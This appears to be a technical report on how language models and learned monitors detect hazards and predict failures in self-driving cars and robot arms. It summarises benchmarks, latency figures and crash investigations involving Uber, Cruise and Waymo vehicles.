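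A model that writes its own assessment doesn't need a list of phrases. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, used such a model to look for semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of ordinary things. In one real case, a Tesla's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car because a truck ahead was carrying unlit ones. Other Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars had detected real lights and real images of signs, so a monitor that looks for perception errors would have found none.

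Elhafsi and colleagues recreated such cases in the simulator CARLA. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a text description, and a language model checked whether anything in it could cause the car to make a mistake. They compared this monitor with two older detectors, both on these cases and on ordinary mistakes by the car's object detector.

| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Perception errors caught | False alarms |
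|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Network uncertainty | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Feature distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model was much better at detecting semantic anomalies but useless for detecting perception errors. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught 42 per cent of those errors. Many of the model's mistakes came from the descriptions, which sometimes mentioned billboards that did not exist. With correct descriptions, it caught all 50 anomalies and raised false alarms in 8 per cent of harmless checks.

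The scoring was generous because a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection. A monitor checks ten times in five seconds, so if an anomaly stayed in view that long, random alarms in 12 per cent of checks would detect it 72 per cent of the time. But the older detectors were scored the same way. In the drives with anomalies, the feature-distance detector raised three times as many false alarms as the language model and still detected only about half as many anomalies.

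### A slow monitor beside a fast planner

A moving robot can't stop and wait for a language model to finish writing. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore combined a fast detector with a slow language model:

1. Before deployment, a small language model converts descriptions of the robot's past observations into lists of numbers and stores them.
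2. During operation, it does the same for each new observation. If even the most similar stored observations are too different, it raises an alarm.
3. The alarm starts a large language model, which decides whether the anomaly is harmless or which fallback the robot should take, such as landing in a field.
4. Until the answer arrives, the robot moves only in ways that keep those fallbacks within reach, which usually means slowing down.

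In 500 simulated scenarios, a delivery drone with this system always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the waiting time did so in only 23 per cent. The large models also judged anomalies fairly well. From text descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of harmless ones.

The guarantee holds only if the large model answers within a set time, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models for a real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The large model also checks only what the small one flags, so it misses any hazard that resembles past observations, even one it would have recognised as dangerous.

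A monitor or driver needs to name a hazard when asked, notice it unprompted, and act on it in time. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

### Naming a hazard when asked

Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, tested whether models can distinguish dangerous scenes from ones that are only unusual. They generated 610 images and labelled each as safe, unusual but harmless, dangerous but ordinary, or both unusual and dangerous. Six models, from the small Ministral 3B to GPT-4.1, received definitions of "hazard" and "anomaly" and judged each image for the two separately.

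When the prompts led the models through the question step by step, the models caught 96 to 99 per cent of the hazards, but only 60 to 73 per cent of the images they called hazardous showed one. Half of the test images showed a hazard, so a model that called every image hazardous would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

Four worked examples in the prompt made the models more selective. They caught 79 to 90 per cent of the hazards, and 75 to 82 per cent of the images they flagged were hazardous. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 caught 90 per cent of the hazards and flagged about 22 per cent of the harmless images. That is far too many false alarms for emergency braking, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot tell hazards from harmless images at all.

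Identifying the danger and choosing a response is harder for models. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on such questions, using 500 road scenes from Bangladesh with rickshaws, roadside markets and waterlogged streets. In 88 to 89 per cent of the images, the models judged correctly whether a major hazard was present, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 89 per cent. They picked the right category, out of 12, less than 40 per cent of the time. One of the models, InternVL3-8B, rated none of the 58 most severe hazards as severe.

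The models also did badly at classifying dangers as immediate or latent (might develop later), with 2 to 12 per cent correct. Some of the errors may come from differences in how the terms are applied, since the researchers had labelled 81 per cent of the scenes "latent" and the line between latent and immediate danger is a matter of judgement.

### Noticing a hazard when nobody asks

In a psychology experiment, people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for a similar effect in language and vision-language models. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lump in the lung and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up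 of the lump, GPT-4o reported it 8 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 53 per cent.

The two language models that judged the answers had read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the test with full answers, the two GPT models still mentioned the second finding only about 20 per cent of the time. The effect also appeared with images. When asked to count ribs, GPT-4o never mentioned a star that Shin had pasted onto the lung, although it nearly always did when asked to describe everything.

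Shin asked models for the status of the vehicle ahead in 36 descriptions of traffic that also included another hazard. The models omitted hazards here too, but less often, perhaps because the hazards were more conspicuous. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. In a smaller test with scans, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding when asked about the lump, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83 per cent of cases.

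The models could have provided the detailed work-up they were asked for and still added a warning. Likewise, a monitor that a designer has asked about traffic lights should still mention a child on the road. Another of Shin's prompts told the models to report nothing but the lump, and in that case it is fair to say they were only following instructions.

A second model can catch dangers that the first leaves out of its report. Shin gave 24 of GPT-4o mini's narrow reports to another model, which checked the original description for omissions and found the missing danger every time. It also raised 3 false alerts in 24 harmless cases. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent. The check takes time, and so does asking an open question instead of a narrow one. In one of Shin's tests, answers to an open request averaged 1,770 characters, compared with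 189 for a single narrow question.

### Braking for a hazard in the path

A vision-language-action model drives the car itself. Developers build one by training a vision-language model further to output a path, sometimes after a few sentences of reasoning. They build world-action models from video-generation models instead, because predicting how a scene will develop may also help with driving.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language-action models and two world-action models on 4,273 real driving scenes, with the car travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. They drew a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into each scene, where the front bumper would be half a second to two seconds later. The rest of the image stayed the same, so any change in the planned path was due to the object.

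The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of safe plans when the model could see the object, which was two seconds ahead. A vehicle travelling at a steady 40 km/h could stop in time by decelerating at about 2.8 m/s², which is much gentler than emergency braking.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
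| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM (world-action) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM (world-action) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models did much better than the others, but the comparison is loose because their scenes came from a different dataset. Even in their best case, 62 per cent of their plans were unsafe. A conventional object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the images, so the smaller detector recognised hazards that the larger models barely reacted to. The inserted objects were not perfectly realistic, but three of the models also failed with real stationary vehicles. When the vehicle was 1.5 seconds ahead, at most 1 per cent of their plans were safe.

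In the vast majority of cases, the Alpamayo models' reasoning text identified the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but the planned path usually did not slow the car enough. Both models still collided in most scenes when the researchers supplied text with an order to stop immediately. The models' own text described stationary cars as stationary in only a third of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and a quarter for Alpamayo 2.

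Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found that a simple classifier could use the internal image features of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 to tell a blocked road from an empty one almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). Yet 58 per cent of the model's plans ran into the obstacle. The planned distance depended mainly on the car's recent speed. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of the model's reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 41 centimetres.

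ReactBench-AD scores one plan at a time, but a real car would get more chances to brake as it approached. Cercola and colleagues therefore let the model replan continuously in simulation. In 13 of 24 scenes where it had to brake for a stopped car, it slowed down but still hit the car.

Without retraining the model, they then added a penalty to its path generation for going past a safe stopping point. Given the obstacle's exact position, the model stopped short of the car in all 24 scenes. It had already been able to brake, and its features had contained the obstacle. This fits Madala and Do's "unknown known", a hazard for which a car has data that it fails to use.

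A real car is not given the exact position, so the researchers estimated it from the model's own features. With this estimate, the share of plans that hit an obstacle at new simulated sites fell from 65 to 12 per cent. This version did not work on images from a second simulator. After the researchers refitted it, it could detect vehicles there but could not reliably tell stopped ones from moving ones.

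Training on ordinary driving, where emergencies are rare, may be part of the cause. ReCogDrive's developers trained it in three stages, and its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8. Theodoridis and colleagues found that, over the same stages, its reaction to a stationary car at low speed shrank from 10.4 to 4.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

### Familiar scenarios with one thing changed

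*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured how well driving models cope with new situations in the CARLA simulator. It used 100 pairs of routes in which both routes have the same road and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales across the whole road. The researchers also adapted a rule-based driver with perfect information to the new scenarios. It completed 95 per cent of the altered routes, so nearly all of them can be solved.

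All seven learned models did worse on the altered routes, and the two that use language models were not consistently more robust than the rest. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79 per cent on the familiar routes to 55 per cent on the altered ones. Orion's fell only from 52 to 46 per cent, but it had already failed on almost half of the familiar routes. TransFuser++, which uses lidar and no language model, had the highest success rate on the altered routes, at 61 per cent.

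Individual scenarios give evidence both for and against vision-language models. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a roadworks site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. But when a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87 per cent of runs, and its text often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. No model reliably stopped for a wall across the road, and in most cases the wall had a photograph of a road on it.

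The four strongest models, including SimLingo, did learn to slow down for more than the exact objects in their training data. In scenarios that called for slowing or stopping for something that looked unfamiliar, their combined score fell by only 7 per cent on average. However, they often overlooked animals with a compact shape, such as pigs and crocodiles.

### What reasoning costs in time

Developers report gains on difficult scenarios when a model reasons only some of the time. In *BLUE* (2026), Ling, Yang and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch compared the driving model SimLingo with and without its written reasoning on 220 simulated routes covering 44 types of scenario. The written reasoning improved driving on 14.5 per cent of the routes, worsened it on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest.

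They then trained a small network to decide, from SimLingo's internal values, when SimLingo should write anything. Its success rate rose from 67 to 76 per cent, and from 82 to 93 per cent in scenarios that require emergency braking. The time per decision fell by more than half. This is good evidence that language can help in difficult situations, but weaker evidence that it can help in new ones. Such benchmarks usually test models on the kinds of scenario they were trained on, as Gerstenecker and colleagues point out.

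The next table converts the delays in these studies into the distance a car travels at 50 km/h. The researchers used different computers, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Time per answer or plan | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model for the fast alarm | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| SimLingo, reasoning only when useful | 0.55 s | 8 m |
| SimLingo, always reasoning | 1.4 s | 19 m |
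| Alpamayo 1.5 | 2.3 s | 32 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, remote | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4, remote | 18.9 s | 262 m |

Hard braking then takes another 12 metres. A model that needs two or three seconds can still warn of roadworks or a flood visible from 100 metres away. It is too slow to react to a child who runs out from behind a van, so the car also needs a faster system that can brake by itself. Faster computers will shorten these delays, though some of that gain will be lost if models reason for longer.

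### What fine-tuning on known hazards shows

Theodoridis and colleagues also tried to teach ReCogDrive to brake. Reinforcement learning was unpromising because it can only reward behaviour the model already produces. Even with 32 attempts per scene, it would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3 per cent of scenes. The researchers instead calculated what a braking car would do and trained the model to copy it.

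The training data contained 11,742 scenes with a pedestrian or car in the path, the same number with the object placed off the path, and the same number of unedited scenes. The harmless scenes kept the model from learning to brake for any pasted object. Training took only 276 steps and changed just the part of the model that generates the path.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in safe plans, pedestrians and cars | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
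| Rise in safe plans, animals | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Score for ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The result for animals matters most here, because the fine-tuning scenes contained none. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that a few actions, such as emergency braking, are enough to handle an endless range of rare scenarios. If so, developers could teach each action using a few known hazards and rely on the vision-language model to recognise other hazards.

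The experiment supports this for solid objects that visibly block the road. The fine-tuning data contained no animals, but the model had already learned about them from the web, so the test shows that a fine-tuned model can use existing knowledge to decide when to brake. It doesn't show how the model would respond to smoke, deep water or a person about to step off the pavement, since none of these looks like an object in the lane. Developers could test this by leaving whole types of danger out of the fine-tuning data, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

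## Do robots know when a learned policy is about to fail?

Robots can only partly predict when a learned policy is about to fail. Monitors for robot arms catch most failures in tasks for which they have recorded examples, but often only as the failure happens. On unfamiliar tasks, they did only somewhat better than chance in a test on a real robot. Newer monitors predict the result of a movement before the robot makes it, and one can stop a gripper half a second before it closes.

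A learned policy is a neural network that converts camera images and joint positions directly into movements. Developers often train it to imitate human demonstrations. It outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part, and the policy then outputs a new chunk based on new images.

### What differs from driving

A robot arm, unlike a car, has to touch objects to do its work. If the gripper approaches a cup slightly off centre, it may push the cup away, and the rest of the plan no longer fits the scene. The arm's tasks also vary more than a car's, from folding cloth to stacking plates. Collecting data from real robots takes up a lot of people's time, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested failure detectors on 2,000 simulated attempts but only 50 real ones.

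According to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), large robot policies succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they have trained on, but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. Failures are therefore plentiful, but they vary so much that it is difficult to train a detector on them. When Xu and colleagues had one policy put a square block on a peg, it sometimes dropped the block early or late, left it tilted, or failed to pick it up. Many detectors therefore learn only from successful attempts.

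A policy's own mistakes also take the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. A person showing how to pick up a cup rarely pushes it to the edge of the table first. A policy that does so has no example to follow, so another mistake becomes more likely. Even without this effect, small risks add up. If each of 200 decisions has a 0.5 per cent chance of putting the robot in a position from which it can't recover, only 37 per cent of attempts succeed:

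$$0.995^{200}\approx 0.37$$

### Can the whole robot still do its task?

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should judge whether the whole robot can still do its task, rather than whether one input looks odd. One example is a delivery drone that fails to detect unfamiliar kinds of objects. Missing a strange bird in the distance is unlikely to matter, but missing a nearby tree can cause a crash. A score for how unusual the image is doesn't capture this difference.

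Judging inputs one at a time also ignores the correlation between them. Developers train a vision network on shuffled images from many trips, but a robot may meet only one kind of weather on a given trip. If that weather causes an error, the error will probably recur in consecutive images. The robot may tolerate one missed detection but not a long run of them.

The robot also influences which inputs it gets. If the drone collected its training data while flying slowly and then flies aggressively, other aircraft may react differently and its predictions of their behaviour may become dangerously wrong. The drone can reduce this risk by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. A household robot can leave an unfamiliar object alone rather than risk dropping it.

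*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) supports the system-level view with an experiment in which two simulated mobile robots had to close boxes whose sizes differed from those in training. The policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts. Three detectors that compared images with those from earlier successes flagged every attempt, including the successes. A monitor of the policy's actions caught 99 per cent of the failures and flagged only 7 per cent of the successes.

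Slow changes need a different kind of monitor. A bolt, for example, can loosen gradually while the robot works normally, until the bolt falls out. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) trains a small network to predict which of two recordings is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, by chance. Each right answer multiplies a running score by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 100. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 per cent. Luo and colleagues don't intend the method to warn of a sudden failure within one attempt, and it can't, because even a network that is always right needs 13 attempts to reach 100.

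### From observation to alarm

A typical failure detector for a learned policy works in three steps:

1. It receives the latest images and joint positions, $O_t$, the planned action chunk, $A_t$, or both.
2. It converts them into a score $s$, which should be higher when failure is more likely.
3. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold for that moment in the task:

$$s(O_t,A_t)>\mu_t+h_t$$

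Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful attempts at time $t$, and $h_t$ is a margin. The threshold varies over time because a successful attempt can score differently while the arm is reaching, grasping or lifting. Designers set the margin by conformal prediction, so that a new successful attempt stays below the threshold throughout with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failed attempts.

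Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failures. The most consistent one came from a network that learns to turn observations from successful attempts into random noise that follows a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of the curve. The tests included passing a hammer between two simulated arms and folding a towel with real ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best score in each test averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. These averages somewhat overstate what a designer could expect, because a designer has to choose one score beforehand.

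The alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the block slipping from the gripper or the hammer falling. False alarms became a problem in unfamiliar conditions. One task started with a crumpled towel next to a spatula, and another used a green towel after the robot had trained with white and grey ones. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, some detectors flagged almost every successful attempt. Thresholds set in the new conditions worked better, but setting them requires successful attempts in those conditions.

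One way to reduce false alarms is to require two signs of trouble. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. They measure uncertainty by drawing many action chunks for the same observation and calculating how widely they scatter. Actions that cluster around clear alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, count as less uncertain than actions spread out between them.

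| Rule for an alarm | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 91% | 35% |
| Either sign | 100% | 95% |
| Both signs, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms | 72% | 16% |

The figures are averages over five tasks, two of them on real robots. The thresholds in the first two rows have no conformal guarantee over the whole attempt. The guarantee in the last row covers only familiar conditions, but the tests also included unfamiliar ones.

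An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 35 per cent can be useful on a robot that often fails, though it would be useless in a car. Under the first rule, 72 per cent of alarms are real if the robot fails in half of its attempts, but only 22 per cent are real if it fails in one attempt in ten.

### Erratic and confident failures

Agia and colleagues divide failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, for instance between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In the other kind, which this report calls a confident failure, the policy steadily does something that doesn't accomplish the task, such as putting an object in the wrong place or standing still.

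Their monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each kind of failure. The first compares successive plans where they overlap. If the policy plans ten movements, carries out two and plans again, the old and new plans overlap by eight movements. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, so the detector draws many plans each time and measures how much the two sets differ. It adds up these differences over the attempt and raises an alarm when the total is too high. The second detector is a vision-language model that takes the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress.

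In the box-closing test, where most failures were erratic, comparing plans caught 99 per cent of them across familiar and unfamiliar boxes combined, while the vision-language model caught 77 per cent. In other simulated tests, where most failures were confident, comparing plans caught only 44 per cent, but the two detectors together caught 93 per cent. When a real robot pushed a chair, the two together caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 successes. With so few failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

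The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable when a robot has stalled but not when it is about to hit something. The model also needed video, because it classified every attempt as a failure when given single images.

Confident failures are common. *Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that 43 per cent of the failures it examined involved a wrong decision. The robot chose the wrong target in 24 per cent of all the failures, and lost track of the order of steps or its own progress in 19 per cent. If a robot smoothly picks up the salt instead of the sugar, its plans are consistent and the images may look ordinary, so a monitor can detect the mistake only if it also uses the instruction.

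Longer tasks make this harder because the meaning of an image depends on what the robot has already done (*Foresight*, 2026). A closed drawer, for example, is correct only if the robot has already put the spoon inside. Agia and colleagues also acknowledge that the two kinds of failure may not cover every case. A robot that makes steady progress while scratching the table doesn't fit either description well.

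### Tasks the monitor has not seen

Gu and colleagues tested whether one monitor could work for many tasks. They trained a small network on the internal features of large vision-language-action models, using successful and failed attempts, then tested it on tasks left out of training. In simulation, the average AUROC on these new tasks was 0.78 for the better of two versions, compared with 0.81 on familiar tasks. In one simulated set of tasks, features from failed attempts at different tasks clustered together, apparently because the arm moved into similar odd positions.

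The real-robot test covered 13 tasks, such as closing a door and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures each. On held-out tasks, no method had an AUROC above 0.64. Successes and failures did not form clearly separate groups in the features. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common.

Some of a failure detector's apparent skill may come from measuring how long an attempt lasts. In one simulator that Gu and colleagues used, an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds but otherwise runs to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would separate successes from failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by scoring all attempts at a task over the same length of time. Römer and colleagues similarly found that monitors that add up a score over the whole attempt, as Sentinel's comparison of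 plans does, did much better when failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones. When Xu and colleagues tested the comparison of plans, its alarms usually came after an average successful attempt would have ended.

### How much warning arrives before harm?

An alarm early in an attempt can still come too late. A robot can break a glass in the first second and then spend a minute failing to pick up the pieces. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) therefore recommends measuring an alarm's timing relative to the decisive event. That event can be hard to identify, as Gu and colleagues found when they marked the moment of failure by hand. A robot that freezes might still recover, and one that repeatedly misses an object has no obvious moment of failure.

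A policy's internal features can give some warning that it is about to fail. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor of a policy on a real robot caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a stove and raised 1 false alarm in 8 successful attempts. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. That is enough time to stop a robot arm, but the operator may have stepped in some time before or after the decisive mistake.

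Another approach is to predict what the planned movements will do. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to recognise failure in images and a second to predict the first network's internal features after the next movements. It raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted future looks enough like failure. The method had the best combined score for accuracy and earliness in all four simulated comparisons with earlier monitors, including those of Gu, Römer and Xu and their respective colleagues.

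On a real robot, Liu and colleagues' monitor had a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent for folding cloth, 90 per cent for stacking plates and 80 per cent for picking up cubes. Gu and colleagues' method reached 69, 89 and 68 per cent, but had the better combined score on cloth. The monitor's prediction adds only about 14 milliseconds to each planning step. But Liu and colleagues trained it on successes and failures of each real task, so the results don't show that it would work on a new task.

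*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of warning before contact. Its monitor starts when the action chunk contains a command to close the gripper. Half a second before the gripper closes, the monitor uses the planned movements to predict the features of the camera images that will be taken half a second after closing. A simple classifier, trained on roughly 250 labelled attempts per task, then estimates the probability of failure. The calculation takes 22 milliseconds, so the robot has time to stop.

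To check whether the alarms were right, the researchers paused the robot for five seconds after each one, with the gripper still open, then let it continue. In 50 attempts per task, the monitor caught 88 per cent of failures with a cup, 100 per cent with a box, 86 per cent with a pencil and 76 per cent with a towel. It also wrongly flagged 8 per cent of successful grasps with the cup, 25 per cent with the box and 11 per cent with the pencil.

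Zheng and colleagues then applied other monitors to the same moments. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, with Xu and colleagues' method in the first row and Gu and colleagues' in the second.

| What the monitor scores | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from successful attempts | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Features learned from successes and failures | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
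| Current images only | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Predicted result of the grasp | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

With the box, the first method rated successful grasps as more suspicious than failed ones. Half a second before contact, nothing has gone wrong yet, so the images of a grasp that is about to fail may look ordinary. The planned movements supply the missing information. When the researchers paired images from a successful attempt with movements from a failed one, the predicted probability of failure rose in 64 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

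Some failures can't be detected before contact, even by a monitor that knows the plan. An opaque jug can look the same empty or full, and a lid can look loose when it is stuck. If two jugs produce identical images, Wan and colleagues' theorem implies that no monitor can tell from those images which one is heavy. Adding joint positions and forces to Zheng and colleagues' monitor made it slightly worse. Before contact, the forces in the arm contain no information about the jug's weight.

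The robot can get that information by lifting the jug a few millimetres and measuring the force, much as a car can test for ice by braking briefly. Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch and sound to failure detectors for faster warnings. A gentle first touch is a reasonable test for a jug, but it could damage a soap bubble or wet paint.

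## What have failures on public roads shown?

In most well-documented failures of self-driving cars, the sensors picked up the hazard but the software misidentified it or misjudged the danger. Failures in which the hazard left no trace in the car's data are harder to find in the records, partly because people may not notice them unless they end in a crash.

Most of the official evidence comes from two American agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects, and a manufacturer that recalls vehicles must file its own account with the agency. For driverless taxis, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive.

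| Case | What the car registered | What it did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | An object of changing class | Began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact | Misidentified |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | An impact, supposedly from the side | Pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Misidentified |
| Waymo, school buses, from September 2025 | A stopped school bus | Stopped or slowed, then drove past | Recognised but misjudged |
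| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Traffic lights without power | Waited for a remote human to reply | Recognised, but the overload was outside each car's data |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | No child until she emerged | Braked, but hit her | Unsensed at first |
| Waymo, San Antonio, April 2026 | Possibly impassable water | Slowed but drove on | Recognised but misjudged |
| Waymo, Phoenix, April 2026 | No closure, despite the signs | Drove into roadworks | Misidentified |
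| Waymo, San Francisco Bay Area, May 2026 | Roadworks in some cases, perhaps not in others | Drove between the cones | Misidentified, misjudged or both |

### People whom the software misidentified or lost

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 44 miles an hour, the car was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped within about 28 metres by braking hard.

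The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to predict that she was moving into the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to limit false alarms, which left 0.2 seconds. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

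Uber had also switched off the emergency brake that Volvo builds into the car. When Volvo simulated the crash with this brake working, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations, so the information needed to stop was in the data.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed that November, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was meant to clear the road after a side impact, so it pulled over and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. An analysis that Cruise's lawyers commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent found that her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or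 track them.

Cruise estimated that without its software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so road testing would probably not have revealed the problem earlier. Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would meet such a case about every 3 to 25 weeks.

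On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car crashed at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the company's recall report on the crash. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had received the officer's instruction seconds earlier and could have stored it, but Waymo's software, like Uber's in Tempe, failed to use information it already had.

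### A child between two queuing cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes five cars queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road in front of it and behind a large SUV. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles an hour. The girl had minor injuries.

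*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's explanation. The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 miles an hour when it hit her. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so on these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 miles an hour.

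This is evidence of fast braking, but it doesn't show whether 17 miles an hour was a sensible speed. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at the start of the school day, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for these surroundings (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The speed limit at the scene was 25 miles an hour, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone had ended about 12 metres earlier.

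A simple calculation shows how much the two miles an hour could have mattered. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. The Waymo car's fell by at least

$$17^2-6^2=253$$

The square of 15 is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped a car travelling at 15 miles an hour before it reached the girl, if she had emerged at the same distance.

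The car could not have detected the girl from its own data until she emerged, but it could detect the gaps between the queuing cars. Those gaps were a known unknown, and if the car made a mistake, it was in assigning them too little risk outside a school.

### Water and roadworks

The flooded road in San Antonio is a purer case of misjudgement. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached the water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, the car detected that the water might be impassable but continued at a lower speed.

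Waymo left the cause field blank. The software may have underestimated the depth, or its designers may have chosen too weak a response to water of unknown depth. The second is more likely, because the report describes a general defect in which cars on faster roads might slow but not stop for water they had flagged as possibly impassable. The danger was on the assessor's list, and the car slowed for it, but not enough.

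On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of floods. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

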